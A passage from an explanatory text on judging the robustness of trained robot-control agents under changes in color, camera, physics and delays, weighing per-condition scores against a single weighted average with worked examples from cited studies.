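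Finally, the buyer should limit the claim to the cells and severities tested, as Wibowo and colleagues recommend. For PIE-G, a justified claim might read, "After training in one fixed scene per task, the agent kept about 70% of its success on three simulated hand tasks under severe color changes and about 19% under severe camera changes." This claim leaves out friction because the tests didn't vary it.

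Combined changes need a separate test, as Stone and colleagues showed with visual distractions. When Chen and colleagues combined changes in physics, delays and other conditions, both of the strong robust algorithms they tested fell below half their normal score.

### The case for one overall score

Reporting separate scores has drawbacks. A buyer has to choose one robot, and a table with a dozen cells may not make the choice obvious. Each cell may rest on few test episodes, so some differences will be due to chance. A seller with many scores can advertise only the best ones. An average whose weights everyone agreed on beforehand would reduce all three problems.

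An average is also the right measure when the buyer knows how often each change will occur and can let good results under one make up for bad results under another. If change k occurs in a share w<sub>k</sub> of episodes and the robot's average return under it is R<sub>k</sub>, the expected return is

$$R_{\text{overall}}=\sum_k w_k R_k$$

Which method scores higher can depend on how the changes are weighted. On the harder Adroit tests, with equal weight on color and camera changes, SGQN averages 41.5% and PIE-G 38%. If 70% of the changes are to color, PIE-G averages about 47% and SGQN about 38%. PIE-G scores higher whenever color changes make up more than five-ninths of the total. Readers can do this calculation for any building if they have the separate color and camera scores, which they can't recover from the average alone.

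The weights often depend on which tests the designers happened to include. For example, an average over RobustRLlib's 220 main settings gives all its weight to changes in dynamics and none to changes in observations, layouts or rewards.

The same problem arises when several measures describe a single shift. Wibowo and colleagues combine success before and after a shift, success at the end and speed of recovery into a shift adaptation score from 0 to 1. In their grid world, DQN had a higher average success rate than PPO after outputs were rounded, 86.7% against 80.7%. PPO still had the higher adaptation score, 0.777 against 0.756, because it recovered sooner and had a higher success rate at the end. A buyer might prefer DQN if every failed delivery matters, or PPO if long-term performance does.

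An overall score is therefore most useful when it is published with its weights and the separate scores. Even then, some failures shouldn't be averaged with other results. Chen and colleagues trained a simulated arm to open a drawer under changed physics, with a limit on how much it could strain its joints. Two algorithms, DR-PPO and SPiDR-PPO, opened the drawer in about 99.6% of episodes. SPiDR-PPO stayed within the strain limit in 84% of episodes, and DR-PPO in none. A buyer who can't accept damaged joints should first set a minimum rate for staying within the limit, then compare averages only among the robots that meet it.
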